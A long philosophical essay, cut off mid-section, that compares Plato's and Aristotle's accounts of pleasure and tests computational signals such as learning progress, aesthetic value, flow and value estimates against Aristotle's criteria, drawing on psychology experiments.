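In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates starts from hunger and eating. He says that disrupting a living creature's natural harmony causes pain and restoring it causes pleasure, so hunger is a kind of disintegration and eating a refilling. The creature also has to notice the refilling to feel pleasure. A sleeping patient on a drip takes in water without pleasure because the patient doesn't notice it. Keramati and Gutkin's modern theory, in which reward is movement toward the body's ideal level, closely resembles this account but does not require the animal to notice the movement.

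Some pleasures do not seem to follow any discomfort. *Two Lectures on Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle* (Price, 2017) explains that Plato accepts this for fine colors and shapes, most smells and sounds, and learning. Plato says these pleasures also fill a lack, but a painless one that people do not notice until it is being filled.

Plato uses this account to argue that pleasure is not good in itself. A process is for the sake of its result, as when people put up with convalescence in order to be well. If every pleasure is a process of returning to a good state, then pleasure has no value apart from that state.

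### Unimpeded activity

Aristotle replies in Book 7 that pleasures are activities. An activity (*energeia*) is the exercise of a capacity a creature already has. A person with closed eyes has the capacity to see, and exercises it by opening them and looking. Looking at a hillside does not have to restore anything.

Aristotle's first argument is that some pleasures involve no pain or appetite. A person can enjoy contemplation, for example, without being deficient in any way (1152b36–1153a2). In Book 10 he adds the pleasures of learning, of smells, of many sights and sounds, and of memories and hopes, and asks what lack these could be refilling (1173b15–20). Plato can answer that the lack was there but went unnoticed. This is hard to refute, because if a lack need not hurt or show itself in any way, we can suppose one behind any pleasure. But for the same reason, the theory no longer explains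 why one smell pleases and another doesn't.

Two more arguments in Book 10 are less convincing. Aristotle says that refilling takes place in the body, but the body is not what feels pleased (1173b7–13). Similarly, the pain a person feels during surgery is different from the cutting. This argument works against anyone who simply equates pleasure with refilling, but Plato also requires the creature to notice the refilling, so he could say that the pleasure is in the noticing. Aristotle also points out that people can walk quickly or become pleased quickly, but cannot *be* pleased quickly (1173a31–b4). This suggests that being pleased is unlike walking, but a fact about which adverbs sound right may not settle what pleasure is.

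Eating and drinking are Plato's best cases, and Aristotle has to explain them too. He holds that while a person recovers, the part that has stayed healthy is active, and the pleasure comes from its activity (Aristotle, 1154b17–20). As evidence, he observes that recovering people enjoy even sharp and bitter things, which they do not enjoy when they are well (1153a2–6). In Price's example, a thirsty man with a bitter ale cares only that it is wet, but once his thirst has gone he wants something that tastes good.

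The observation is correct, but it doesn't favor Aristotle's account over a restoration theory, which also predicts that the man will enjoy bitter ale only while he is thirsty. Similarly, rats start to like very salty water when they are short of sodium.

Aristotle then says pleasure should be called an unimpeded activity of the natural state, rather than a perceived process (1153a13–15). Illness can impede an activity, and so can a pleasure from some other source. The pleasure of thinking, however, makes people think more (1153a20–23).

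In *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια*, Wolfsdorf argues that Aristotle leaves unclear which activity is the pleasure when a thirsty person drinks. Aristotle locates the pleasure in the appetites, which suggests that it is the activity of satisfying a desire. But if bitter things become pleasant, the sense of taste must also be involved, and Aristotle never explains how the two fit together. On Price's reading, whatever still works well in the thirsty person responds to whatever suits it in the drink. This indicates where to look for the activity but not what it is, so Wolfsdorf's objection stands. The gap is awkward because Aristotle offers his theory as a replacement for Plato's, which easily explains the pleasure of quenching thirst.

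### Whole at every moment

Aristotle starts afresh in Book 10 by comparing seeing with building (1174a14–b14). Seeing is complete at any moment. If you look at a harbor for a minute, the first ten seconds are already seeing. Building is a process (*kinesis*), which is complete only when it reaches its end. Aristotle's own example is a temple, where fitting the stones together is a different job from fluting the columns, and both differ from making the temple.

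Aristotle argues that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at any moment. Someone who enjoys a view of a harbor for ten seconds has already enjoyed it, and looking longer adds enjoyment but doesn't complete anything. A process takes time and is incomplete until it ends, so he concludes that pleasure cannot be a process.

This raises a puzzle, because Aristotle also mentions people who enjoy building (1175a34–35). The best answer is probably that they enjoy exercising their skill. A bricklayer's skill is fully at work in each well-laid brick, even though the house is unfinished. The same work is then a process if we describe it by its product and an activity if we describe it by the skill. Aristotle's claim is more persuasive for looking at a view than for following a melody, joke or plot, where much of the pleasure depends on how one part follows another.

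Aristotle says that although pleasure is whole at every moment, no one feels it continuously, because no one can stay active continuously. New things delight people because their minds are at first intensely active about them, and the pleasure dulls as this activity relaxes (1175a3–10). On this explanation, familiar things please less because people engage with them less, so expecting something would not by itself reduce the pleasure.

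### How pleasure completes an activity

Aristotle thinks an activity is most complete, and most pleasant, when a capacity in good condition meets the finest object it can have (1174b14–23). When someone with sharp eyes looks at a fine painting, the eyes and the painting both help to make the seeing complete. Pleasure also completes it, but in a different way, just as a doctor and health are causes of being healthy in different ways (1174b23–26). The doctor brings it about, and health is what being healthy consists in. Aristotle says pleasure completes the activity "as an end which supervenes", like the bloom on people in their prime (1174b31–33).

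Wolfsdorf, building on work by Peter Hadreas, argues that most translators are wrong to write "the bloom of youth". Elsewhere Aristotle contrasts the prime of life with youth, and in the *Rhetoric* he puts the prime at 30 to 35 for the body and 49 for the mind, so the bloom would be something like maturity. Wolfsdorf also notes that the Greek participle for "supervening" occurs in only one other place in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a passage in Book 2 that treats the pleasure or pain that comes with an action as a sign of character. This is some reason to think that Aristotle means the same pleasure in both places, so that what he says about seeing in Book 10 also applies to the official who gladly refuses a bribe.

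Aristotle uses "complete" to mean both having no missing parts and being as good as an activity of that kind can be. Seeing is always complete in the first sense, but it may not be in the second. Pleasure completes an activity in the second sense, by adding to its worth.

#### Whether Aristotle says what pleasure is

At the start of chapter 4, Aristotle promises to explain what pleasure is, or what kind of thing it is. Wolfsdorf objects that Aristotle does only the second. Aristotle says that pleasure is whole, accompanies activities and completes them. But he denies that it is perception or thought, separates it from desire, and says it accompanies emotions rather than being one. This rules out all the usual categories of his psychology. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already complained that the difficulty reduced Aristotle to "sheer babble".

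Strohl, in *Aristotle on the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, thinks the simile of the bloom does answer the question. On his reading, pleasure is the perfection an activity has when capacity and object fit each other, rather than a feeling the activity produces or a reward or incentive for acting. Lesser pleasures have a lesser kind of fit. For example, Strohl sometimes craves a cheap diner breakfast, and would then enjoy it more than a good one because it suits his state.

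Price considers this view but prefers to treat pleasure as a second perfection, which always accompanies the act's own perfection and which the person experiences. Good people enjoy acting nobly, and the nobility of the act is what makes it a perfect act of its kind. If their pleasure simply were that perfection, they could not take pleasure *in* it.

Price's argument seems right about the official who hands back the envelope. She is glad that she is acting honestly, and her gladness is not the same thing as her honesty. But a second perfection that people experience is close to what Wolfsdorf says Aristotle left unexplained. Strohl's reading would fully answer this objection, but it makes pleasure a matter of fit, which raises the question of why a good fit should feel like anything.

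Strohl and Price do agree that the pleasure is not what makes good people act. Aristotle says that people would choose to see, to remember, to know and to have the virtues even if no pleasure followed (1174a4–8).

#### Whether the two books agree

In Book 7 Aristotle says that pleasures are activities, but in Book 10 he calls it strange to think that pleasure is perception or thought (1175b34). Wolfsdorf concludes that Aristotle changed his mind for the better, because in Book 7 he had confused enjoyment with the thing enjoyed and in Book 10 he separated them.

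Price thinks Books 7 and 10 can be reconciled. People use "pleasures" in the plural for the things they enjoy, as when someone says that gardening is one of their pleasures. Gardening is an activity, so Book 7 is right that pleasures are activities, while Book 10 is about the pleasure people take in them. This reading fits much of Book 7, but not the formula about unimpeded activity, where Aristotle uses the singular. Price allows that Aristotle had not yet drawn the distinction clearly, which makes Price's view fairly close to Wolfsdorf's. The dispute matters less than it might for choosing between learned signals, because in both books pleasure depends on a capacity working well rather than on getting something afterward.

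### Proper and alien pleasures

Aristotle argues that pleasures differ in kind by pointing out that people who love the flute cannot follow a discussion if they overhear someone playing one (1175b1–6). Their pleasure in the flute disrupts the discussion, whereas if pleasure were the same whatever its source, more of it should help with any activity, as better light helps with both reading and sewing. Similarly, he observes that people in the theater eat the most sweets when the actors are bad.

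Each activity therefore has a proper pleasure, which belongs to it and strengthens it. Those who enjoy geometry grasp its problems better and become geometers, and lovers of music and building make progress in the same way (1175a30–35). Proper pleasure makes an activity more exact, longer lasting and better. An alien pleasure, one that comes from something else, destroys the activity much as a proper pain does, though less thoroughly. Someone who hates doing sums, for example, feels a proper pain and so doesn't do them (1175b13–24).

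The examples do not establish whether enjoyment or skill comes first. People who are good at geometry might enjoy it because they are good at it. Aristotle could accept some of this, since he thinks a capacity in good condition makes for more pleasure, but his claim that pleasure strengthens the activity also requires enjoyment to improve how well people do it. This is plausible, because someone who enjoys a problem will stay with it longer and notice more.

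Strohl argues that pleasures differ so much in kind that reading a Russian novel and eating a cupcake have no feeling in common that we could call the pleasure of both. Yet the two pleasures can compete. Aristotle says that the more pleasant activity drives out the other, and more so if it is much more pleasant (1175b6–10), so one pleasure must in some sense be able to exceed the other.

Proper pleasures are also as good or bad as their activities (1175b24–28). A skilled swindler may enjoy swindling, but that pleasure is bad. Aristotle suggests in Book 10 that nobody can have the pleasure of a just person without being just (1173b28–31). If so, a corrupt official who returned one bribe to impress a supervisor might enjoy the supervisor's praise, but could not enjoy refusing the bribe as an honest official does.

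### Appetite

Aristotle distinguishes pleasure from appetite (*epithumia*), which aims at what is pleasant. The desire for an activity is separate from the activity in time and in nature, whereas the pleasure is so close to the activity that people dispute whether the two are the same (1175b30–33).

Appetite also involves pain. In Book 3, Aristotle says that intemperate people suffer both when they fail to get a pleasure and when they merely have an appetite for it, though it seems odd to feel pain on account of pleasure (1119a3–5). Temperate people do not suffer when pleasant things are absent, and their appetites are moderate.

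People can pursue pleasure without much appetite. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle judges those who pursue excessive pleasures with little or no appetite more harshly than those driven by a strong appetite. He asks what the first group would do if they had a strong appetite. He also describes people who deliberately make themselves thirsty because they have nothing else to enjoy (1154b3–6).

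This resembles the split between wanting and liking. Appetite, like wanting, comes before the reward and moves the animal toward it, while pleasure, like liking, occurs while the animal has it. Aristotle says that hounds delight in eating a hare, not in its scent, which is only a cue that the hare is there. Likewise, he says, a lion that hears an ox lowing appears to delight in the sound but is really glad of the coming meal (Aristotle, 1118a18–23). Berridge would add that a cue can become attractive in its own right, as a metal lever did for the rats that nibbled it.

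Appetite and wanting differ in several ways. For Aristotle, appetite aims at the pleasant, so he has no obvious way to describe rats that climb over a barrier to reach a rod that shocks them, and no easy way to describe the man who still wants heroin but expects no pleasure from it. Wanting also need not be painful, since on Berridge's account hunger motivates mainly by making food more attractive.

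However, liking is a reaction to something received, while Aristotle's pleasure completes something a person does. The two overlap when someone tastes sugar, because tasting is an activity of a sense, but not when someone does geometry. Berridge also thinks liking can occur without any feeling, whereas in Wolfsdorf's view the activity that Aristotle identifies with pleasure is a conscious event. Aristotle made nearly the same distinction as the one between wanting and liking, but for different reasons, so it would be a mistake to credit him with discovering them.

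Appetite also helps to describe the official who refuses the bribe and regrets the money. In Book 2 Aristotle calls a person who resents abstaining intemperate (1104b5–7), but a translator's note to *Book II* explains that he is using the word loosely. The official is closer to what Aristotle elsewhere calls self-controlled. Self-controlled people act well against their appetites, and they necessarily feel pain because they are always thwarting their own passions. According to the note, the pain lessens as they come nearer to temperance.

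### Pleasures of memory and expectation

In the *Rhetoric* (1370b), a handbook on persuasion, Aristotle says that people who are feverish and thirsty enjoy remembering what they used to drink and looking forward to drinking again. He explains this by treating imagination as a weak form of sensation. Someone who remembers or expects a thing pictures it, and if the thing is pleasant, the picture can be pleasant too.

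Aristotle finds the same pleasure in lovers who write about the person they miss, and in mourners who remember the dead. Anger is partly pleasant because angry people look forward to revenge. He adds that nobody gets angry with a person they have no chance of taking revenge on. This is surely false, but it shows how closely he ties the pleasure to a real prospect of revenge.

The chapter opens by defining pleasure as a movement that consciously brings the soul back to its normal state. This is Plato's view, which Aristotle rejects in the *Ethics*, so the definition is poor evidence of what he thought. Price reports two explanations for its use here: Aristotle may have borrowed a common view that was close enough to the truth for a public speaker, or he may have used Plato's theory as a background for popular opinions about pleasure. The remarks about memory and hope are better evidence, since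 memories and hopes reappear in Book 10 of the *Ethics* among the pleasures that do not presuppose pain.

These pleasures of anticipation explain how an appetite can feel good and bad at once. The thirst hurts, but imagining a drink is pleasant. They may also explain why people reported being happier after choosing a promising gamble whose result they never saw. On Aristotle's account, they were enjoying the activity of imagining a win. Expecting a drink likewise has its own pleasure, separate from the pleasure of drinking.

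The philosopher Terence Penelhum drew a related distinction in the 1960s, which Wolfsdorf uses to interpret Aristotle. A person can enjoy playing chess, or be pleased *that* they have made the winning move. Enjoyment requires attention and stops when the activity stops. Being pleased that something is so requires a belief, and it can continue after the activity ends. Wolfsdorf thinks Aristotle is explaining enjoyment. Byrnes's account of pleasure in a thought could explain why the honest official is pleased that she refused, but Aristotle is asking whether she enjoys refusing.

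### The courageous person's wounds

Courage is the hardest case for the idea that good people enjoy acting well. Aristotle admits in Book 3 that wounds and death are painful to courageous people, who face them because it is noble to do so (1117b7–9). The better and happier people are, the more it pains them to lose their lives knowingly, because their lives are worth more (1117b9–13). He adds that professional soldiers may make better fighters than the truly courageous, because they have less to lose.

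Aristotle compares courage to boxing. Boxers want the crown and the honors, which are pleasant, but the blows and the training hurt so much that the prize seems not to be pleasant at all. The goal of courage is also pleasant, but circumstances hide this. He concludes that the exercise of virtue is not always pleasant, except insofar as it attains its goal (1117b15–16).

That seems to conflict with Book 2, where the courageous person stands firm with delight or at least without pain. The two passages are consistent if they describe different pains. Cowards mind having to stand their ground, while courageous people mind dying but not standing their ground. In the terms of Book 10, the coward's pain is proper to the activity and weakens it, and the courageous person's pain comes from outside the activity.

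This reading is reasonable, but a defender of Aristotle could misuse it by calling any inconvenient pain an outside one. We can check for this using the effects Aristotle attributes to proper pains. Pain that makes people hold their position less firmly or look for ways out of it is probably pain at the activity, while grief for their lives that leaves them holding it just as well probably is not. The check is imperfect because severe pain from any source can break someone's concentration.

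If the official gives up only money by refusing the bribe, she resembles the temperate person and should feel no regret. But if the people offering it will have her dismissed, and her family will lose their home, she may grieve over the house and still be as honest as the official who refused gladly.

### Six tests for a signal

Aristotle's claims about pleasure supply six tests for any quantity in a brain or a program that might be pleasure in an activity, though he did not list them as conditions himself. If Wolfsdorf is right that Aristotle never says what pleasure is, a signal that passed all six would have the role of pleasure, but we still wouldn't know whether it was pleasure.

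1. The signal is present throughout the doing (1174b5–6). If it occurs only at the start, or only when a result arrives, it may be pleasure in expecting or in succeeding.
2. It is specific to the activity (1175a21–28). The signal for following an argument should differ in kind from the signal for hearing a flute, and a difference in size alone is not enough.
3. It strengthens the activity (1175a30–b1). With more of the signal, people should do the thing more exactly and keep at it longer. If they only start it more often, appetite would explain that equally well.
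4. It tracks how well they do it (1174b14–23). A chess player who plays beautifully and loses should have more of it than one who blunders and wins. The standard is the activity's own, so a swindler can pass this test.
5. It needs no prior lack (1152b36–1153a2). The signal may accompany a drink that ends a thirst, but it must also be able to occur in someone who is missing nothing.
6. It separates the glad from the merely self-controlled when both do the same thing (1104b3–8). It should be higher in the official who refuses gladly than in the one who refuses and regrets the money, even if neither has ever taken a bribe. Grief over a real loss, such as the family's house, should not count against either of them.

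## Whether practice can make an activity enjoyable

Aristotle thinks people come to enjoy acting well by practicing it. For that to happen, practice must change what they enjoy, not just what they do or how strongly they want to do it. An official who has returned fifty bribes might do it from habit, or because she wants her colleagues' good opinion, and still find it as unpleasant as she did the first time.

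### Foods people learn to like

Liking for a taste can change, as it does in rats and people after a food has made them sick. Dayan, who treats liking as an early guess at a food's worth, describes this as a change in the guess itself. The new guess can be wrong, because an animal may come to dislike a food that did not cause its illness. It may then avoid the food and never find out it was harmless. If activities work the same way, someone whose first attempts at honesty go badly might give up before they could learn to enjoy it.

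Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggest that an animal's planning system learns a food's new value through a change in liking. If so, the animal has to taste the food again before it can plan accordingly. This would explain why some rats newly short of sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it. Similarly, telling someone that honesty is pleasant may be useless if they have not yet enjoyed being honest.

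Learning to like a food seems to be harder than learning to dislike one. According to Dayan, when a new flavor turns out to be nourishing, how much an animal likes it changes much less than how much the animal wants it. Researchers originally expected that animals would come to enjoy the flavor more, and that this would explain why they ate more of it. A child who keeps doing sums might likewise want to do them more without enjoying them more.

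Chili is an example of learning to like something unpleasant. It contains capsaicin, which activates nerve endings that respond to painful heat, and young children usually reject it. Many adults who grew up with it say they enjoy the burn. Because they are describing the sensation itself, their reports are better evidence that liking has changed than requests for more hot sauce, which are only a sign of wanting.

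### Paying people for effort

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tried to make mental effort attractive by paying for it. In the laboratory, 121 people watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier, which is harder the further back the match is. After each block of letters, one group earned more money if their hearts showed signs of greater effort, while the other group got random amounts.

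Everyone then added up sets of four numbers, choosing the difficulty of the problems from five levels. They knew they would get no more money and no feedback. The group that had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at math.

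The researchers then ran the experiment online with five more samples, totaling 1,457 people. The difference was significant in only two samples, but it was in the same direction in all five. The combined effect was 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what people had learned. In the laboratory, the hardest letter task always paid the first group at least 40 cents, and the easiest never paid them more than 5. Online, that group's pay depended only on difficulty. People may therefore have learned that hard tasks pay, rather than that effort pays. Clay and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The experiment also measured wanting rather than liking because, as they point out, the choices cannot show whether people enjoyed the effort or whether effort had become a cue that attracted them, as a lever attracted the rats.

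#### Smiling after hard sums

Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, tested for liking. They trained 194 people in a similar way, but paid one group solely by the heart measure, regardless of task difficulty. Each person in the other group received the same total pay as someone in the first, spread randomly over the blocks. Everyone then did 40 unpaid sums, half of them hard, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

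The group that had earned money for effort smiled more than the other group after the hard sums, but not before or during them. The groups did not differ in how much they said they wanted to do the sums or liked doing them, and a Bayesian analysis strongly favored no difference.

People may have smiled because they were relieved that a hard sum was over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the group paid for effort, people who smiled more on average also tended to give the hard sums higher liking ratings. But the analysis found no reliable link between smiling and liking from one sum to the next within the same person. Such a link would have been much better evidence that the smiles expressed enjoyment of the sums.

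Even if people did feel pleasure, it came after the effort, so it fails Aristotle's first test, which requires a signal that lasts throughout the activity. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people smiled afterward because the money in training had also come afterward. If so, they had learned to enjoy *having made* an effort. The result suggests that the timing of a reward affects which moment becomes pleasant, which is useful to anyone who designs training. Nobody seems to have tested whether rewards given during the effort would make the effort itself pleasant.

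#### Practice without a special reward

People might also come to enjoy effort just by exerting themselves regularly. Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026), in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, assigned 34 young adults to hard jumping exercises three times a week and 28 others to carry on as normal. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rode an exercise bike and answered the question "How much do you like exerting yourself right now?" The training did not change their answers or how hard they rode when they could choose their own pace, so neither liking nor wanting increased.

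This is evidence against a quick, general change, but it is not a close test of Aristotle's claim. He says that people come to enjoy what they practice, but these people practiced jumping and were then tested on a bike. The training also improved their jumps without making them fitter overall. An earlier study by Bernacer and colleagues tested people on something closer to what they had practiced. After three months of gentle exercise, people who had been inactive gave less weight to effort in their choices. But choices measure wanting rather than enjoyment, so we still need a study that asks people how much they enjoy jumping before and after weeks of practicing it.

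Feelings about effort can change faster than this when people get feedback. In *Breaking Procrastination Down* (2026), people who received feedback as they completed each part of a task found the effort more rewarding, though they did not report trying harder. The researchers doubt that anyone learned to value effort in a single session. They think the feedback reminded people of earlier occasions when effort had been rewarded. Still, the study measured how effort felt, and it suggests that this can change separately from how hard people try.

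### When rewards reduce interest

Rewards can also make people less interested in something they already enjoy. In the early 1970s, Edward Deci rewarded people for solving puzzles and writing headlines for a student newspaper. Mark Lepper and colleagues rewarded nursery school children for drawing. They chose the half of the children who had initially shown the most interest in it. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reports that in both studies, once the rewards stopped, people who had received them did less of the activity than people who had not.

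Two meta-analyses of this kind of experiment covered 124 and 128 studies. Most of the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children, so they are less informative about adults who have practiced something for years.

Researchers usually measure interest in one of two ways. They see how long people continue an activity when left alone with it, which measures wanting, or they ask people how interesting and enjoyable it was, which is closer to measuring liking. *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* summarizes a meta-analysis that examined the two measures separately.

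| Kind of reward | Time spent freely | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | increased | increased |
| Unexpected reward | no effect | no effect |
| Reward for doing well | reduced | no reduction |
| Other expected rewards tied to the task | reduced | reduced, but less |

Rewards therefore seem to harm wanting more than liking. A child who has received prizes for good drawings may stop drawing once the prizes stop, but still say that drawing is fun. But reported enjoyment is a less sensitive measure, because children might say a game was fun just to be polite.

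The timing of a reward may also matter. In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, people who got an extra reward immediately for a reading task reported more intrinsic motivation than people whose reward came later. The difference remained after the researchers changed the timing. This comparison doesn't show whether an immediate reward is better than no reward.

Deci's and Lepper's results concern different things from those of Clay's group, so the two don't conflict. Clay and colleagues tested people on sums because they expected that pay might make them less willing to continue the letter task. Paying people for a task could make them more willing to try hard things in general but less interested in that task. This would be a reason to teach honesty by praising a child who returns a lost wallet rather than paying them.

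### Learning progress

All these experiments add something to an activity from outside, such as money or praise. Aristotle's proper pleasure belongs to the activity itself, so a better candidate would be a signal that the doing produces. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for improving its own predictions, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built robots that choose activities in this way. The simplest version is

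learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

The error here is how badly the learner predicts what it will see or hear. Unlike the reward prediction error δ, it does not depend on whether the result is good. A pianist learning a new piece might expect one sound and get another 16 times per page in the first week, 8 times in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. Her learning progress is the drop from the previous week, which is 8 in the second week, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth.

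Rewarding a program for learning progress works better than rewarding it for surprise. A program rewarded for surprise could watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. Neither static nor a blank wall allows any learning progress, so a program rewarded for progress would leave both and find something it could learn.

In Blain and Rutledge's car races, happiness tracked what helped people learn, which gives some support to the idea that people enjoy progress. But Chew's volunteers enjoyed their clean runs without noticeably improving, so progress cannot be the only source of pleasure in doing something well.

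### Ease of processing

People tend to prefer things that are easy to perceive, including typical members of a category and things they have met several times before. They also get bored, and they value experiences they can learn from. Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, combine these tendencies in one formula. Leaving out a constant, it is

aesthetic value = a × r + b × (V after − V before)

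Here r is the ease of processing, defined as the logarithm of how probable the current sight or sound is, given what the person has learned so far. V is how easily the person can expect to process future sights and sounds, so the change in V is the benefit of what they have just learned. The weights a and b set how much r and the change in V count.

For example, suppose a melody has a single feature with a value of 4, and a listener's expectation starts at 0. Each hearing moves the expectation halfway toward the melody's value. If the listener's expectations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ease is minus half the square of the gap, again leaving out a constant. If the listener expects to hear more melodies like this one, the same expression gives V.

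| Hearing | Gap | Ease (r) | Change in V | Value if a = 1, b = 1 | Value if a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −8 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the listener comes to like the melody more with repetition. If learning counts twice as much as ease, the listener likes it best the first time and then loses interest. In this example, the pattern changes when b is 4/3 of a. Brielmann and Dayan report that a simple version of their model accounts for existing data on how exposure, complexity and symmetry affect people's judgments. That is encouraging, but a formula that can predict both growing enjoyment and growing boredom is hard to test unless researchers measure the weights independently.

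Dayan connects this formula to his shaping theory, in which the shaping function could measure how well a person's senses fit what they are likely to encounter. Hearing a melody improves that fit in two ways. The listener gets better at processing the melody, which is learning progress. They also come to expect it slightly more often in future, and the value of this change depends on how easily they can already process it. Both kinds of aesthetic pleasure would then be changes in one function. But if the person heard the melody repeatedly with nothing else in between, their expectations would eventually stop changing, and the pleasure of ease would disappear along with the pleasure of learning.

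In *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, López and Triesch (2026) trained neural networks to compress and redraw photographs of faces, without using any data on which faces people found attractive. They then calculated how hard each of 597 new faces was for a network by adding how inaccurately it redrew the face to how unusual a code it needed to do so. People tended to rate the easier faces as more attractive. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the training photographs, and it was positive in every combination of sex and ethnicity they examined.

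The result is consistent, but a correlation of 0.3 means that ease accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in ratings. Judging a face attractive is also different from enjoying looking at it.

### Flow

Flow is the psychologists' name for being immersed in what one is doing. In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022), it depends on how much a person's means tell them about whether they will reach their end. In a darts game, the means M might be hitting or missing the bullseye, and the end E might be winning or not winning a prize. The formula is

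I(M;E) = H(E) − H(E|M)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the end before the dart lands, and H(E|M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If the player hits half the time, and a hit always wins the prize and a miss never does, the dart removes all the uncertainty and I(M;E) is 1 bit. If the prize has nothing to do with the dart, I(M;E) is zero.

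#### The tile game

To test the theory, Melnikoff and colleagues had people try to press the space bar before a tile disappeared. The researchers controlled how often people succeeded by secretly keeping the tile on the screen either too briefly for anyone to respond or long enough for almost everyone. A jackpot was worth ten cents. The table shows three versions in which people hit the tile half the time.

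| Chance of a jackpot after a hit | After a miss | Average pay per round | I(M;E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5 cents | 0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 cents | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 5 cents | 1 |

The average reward is the same in all three, so a learner that maximized only average reward would have no preference. In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, participants found games with a higher I(M;E) more immersive. In the second, they were also more likely to choose such a game when asked which they would play again, but they did not report enjoying it significantly more. This is stronger evidence that I(M;E) is linked to wanting than to liking.

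In the third experiment, a hit always won the jackpot, while a miss cost nothing in one version, two cents in another, and either nothing or two cents at random in a third. The random version has the highest I(M;E), at 1.5 bits compared with 1 for the others, because the tile can reveal more possible results. This led to the surprising prediction that people would find it the most immersive, although it was neither the most generous nor the most punishing, and they did. They enjoyed it more than the version in which every miss cost money, but not significantly more than the one in which misses were free.

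In a fourth experiment, 941 people either played the game or watched it. Only the players' immersion increased with the information, which suggests that the person has to bring about the means. This is an advantage over theories of perception, since pleasure in an activity, as Aristotle describes it, should also depend on doing it.

In the fifth experiment, 397 people played two hand games against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely results and an I(M;E) of 1.58, while Odds vs. Evens has two and an I(M;E) of 1. People found Rock, Paper, Scissors more immersive and more enjoyable, although it paid a third less on average. The games differ in other ways, such as how many hands a player can choose from, so this experiment supports the formula less strongly than the tile game does.

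Across the five experiments, the effects on enjoyment depended more on how the researchers processed the data than the effects on immersion did. Melnikoff and colleagues cite slot machines as an example of high I(M;E). Someone can be absorbed in a slot machine for hours without enjoying it much, so a good theory of immersion may not be a theory of pleasure.

### The pianist

A pianist who has played the same sonata for thirty years may play it almost perfectly, with full attention, and enjoy it more than she did as a student. None of these experiments included anyone like her, but her case is not strange. Aristotle would expect her pleasure to be great, because she is exercising a capacity in excellent condition on a fine object.

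The pianist's learning progress is close to zero. A defender of Schmidhuber's idea could reply that she is still discovering small things in the music, and that these are what she enjoys. That may be true of many great pianists. But if she were seventy and her fingers became slightly less reliable each year, her learning progress would be slightly negative, and it would be odd to conclude that she cannot be enjoying herself.

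Flow has a similar problem. A player's result in the tile game can carry information about the jackpot only if the player might miss, so I(M;E) can never exceed the uncertainty about the means. A student with an even chance of playing a passage cleanly has up to 1 bit. The pianist, who succeeds 999 times in 1,000, has at most 0.011 bits. Melnikoff and colleagues, who accept that M and E depend on how a person sees the task, could answer that she no longer thinks of her means as hitting the right notes. She may be trying to shape each phrase, and how a phrase will come out is still uncertain. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute unless researchers ask her what she is trying to do before they calculate anything.

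Ease is a better candidate for pleasure, since it increases with practice and stays high. But the pianist probably finds a C major scale easier than the sonata, and she would hardly enjoy it more.

| | Student learning the sonata | Pianist playing the sonata | Pianist playing a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | high | about zero | about zero |
| Ease | low | high | highest |
| Flow, if the aim is the right notes | high | about zero | about zero |
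| Likely pleasure | some | great | little |

None of the other rows matches the last one, and neither does any weighted sum of them. For the pianist, the scale would score at least as high as the sonata whatever the weights.

Ease also fails to explain why some practiced actions, such as Guthrie's smoking a cigarette without noticing, give no pleasure. Aristotle's point that pleasure dulls as the mind's activity relaxes would explain this. On that view, practice makes an activity more enjoyable only if the person keeps paying attention to it. An official who returns envelopes without thinking may have stopped minding it without coming to enjoy it.

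One could design a signal that fits the pianist better, such as the difference between how easily she processes a piece and how easily an untrained person would. The difference would be large for the sonata, even when she is seventy, and small for the scale. But it is easy to invent a formula that fits a case when one has already decided the answer, and one would also have to explain why a brain would keep track of how an untrained person hears the music. A fairer test would be to have pianists rate their enjoyment of many pieces, some new, some half learned and some learned decades ago, and see which signal predicts the ratings.

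## Whether a value estimate is pleasure in acting or only craving

A pianist halfway through a sonata may be absorbed in the music, or she may be looking forward to the applause. A critic's value estimate seems more like looking forward. This suggests a short argument that the estimate is not pleasure in acting:

1. A value estimate predicts reward that is still to come.
2. Pleasure in acting is pleasure in what one is doing now.
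3. So a value estimate is not pleasure in acting.

The further claim that the estimate is only craving needs its own defense. Someone might make this claim because the estimate draws the learner toward something it does not yet have.

The claim about prediction is nearly right. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), which uses value estimates to steer a language model through math problems, distinguishes a reward, which depends only on the steps already taken, from a value, which depends on where those steps are likely to lead. But the reward still to come includes whatever the present step is about to earn. If the pianist earned a point for every bar, her estimate at the start of a bar would add the point for that bar to the points for all the later ones. The estimate would be partly about what she is doing now, but that part would not be separate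 from the total.

### Two ways to earn ten points

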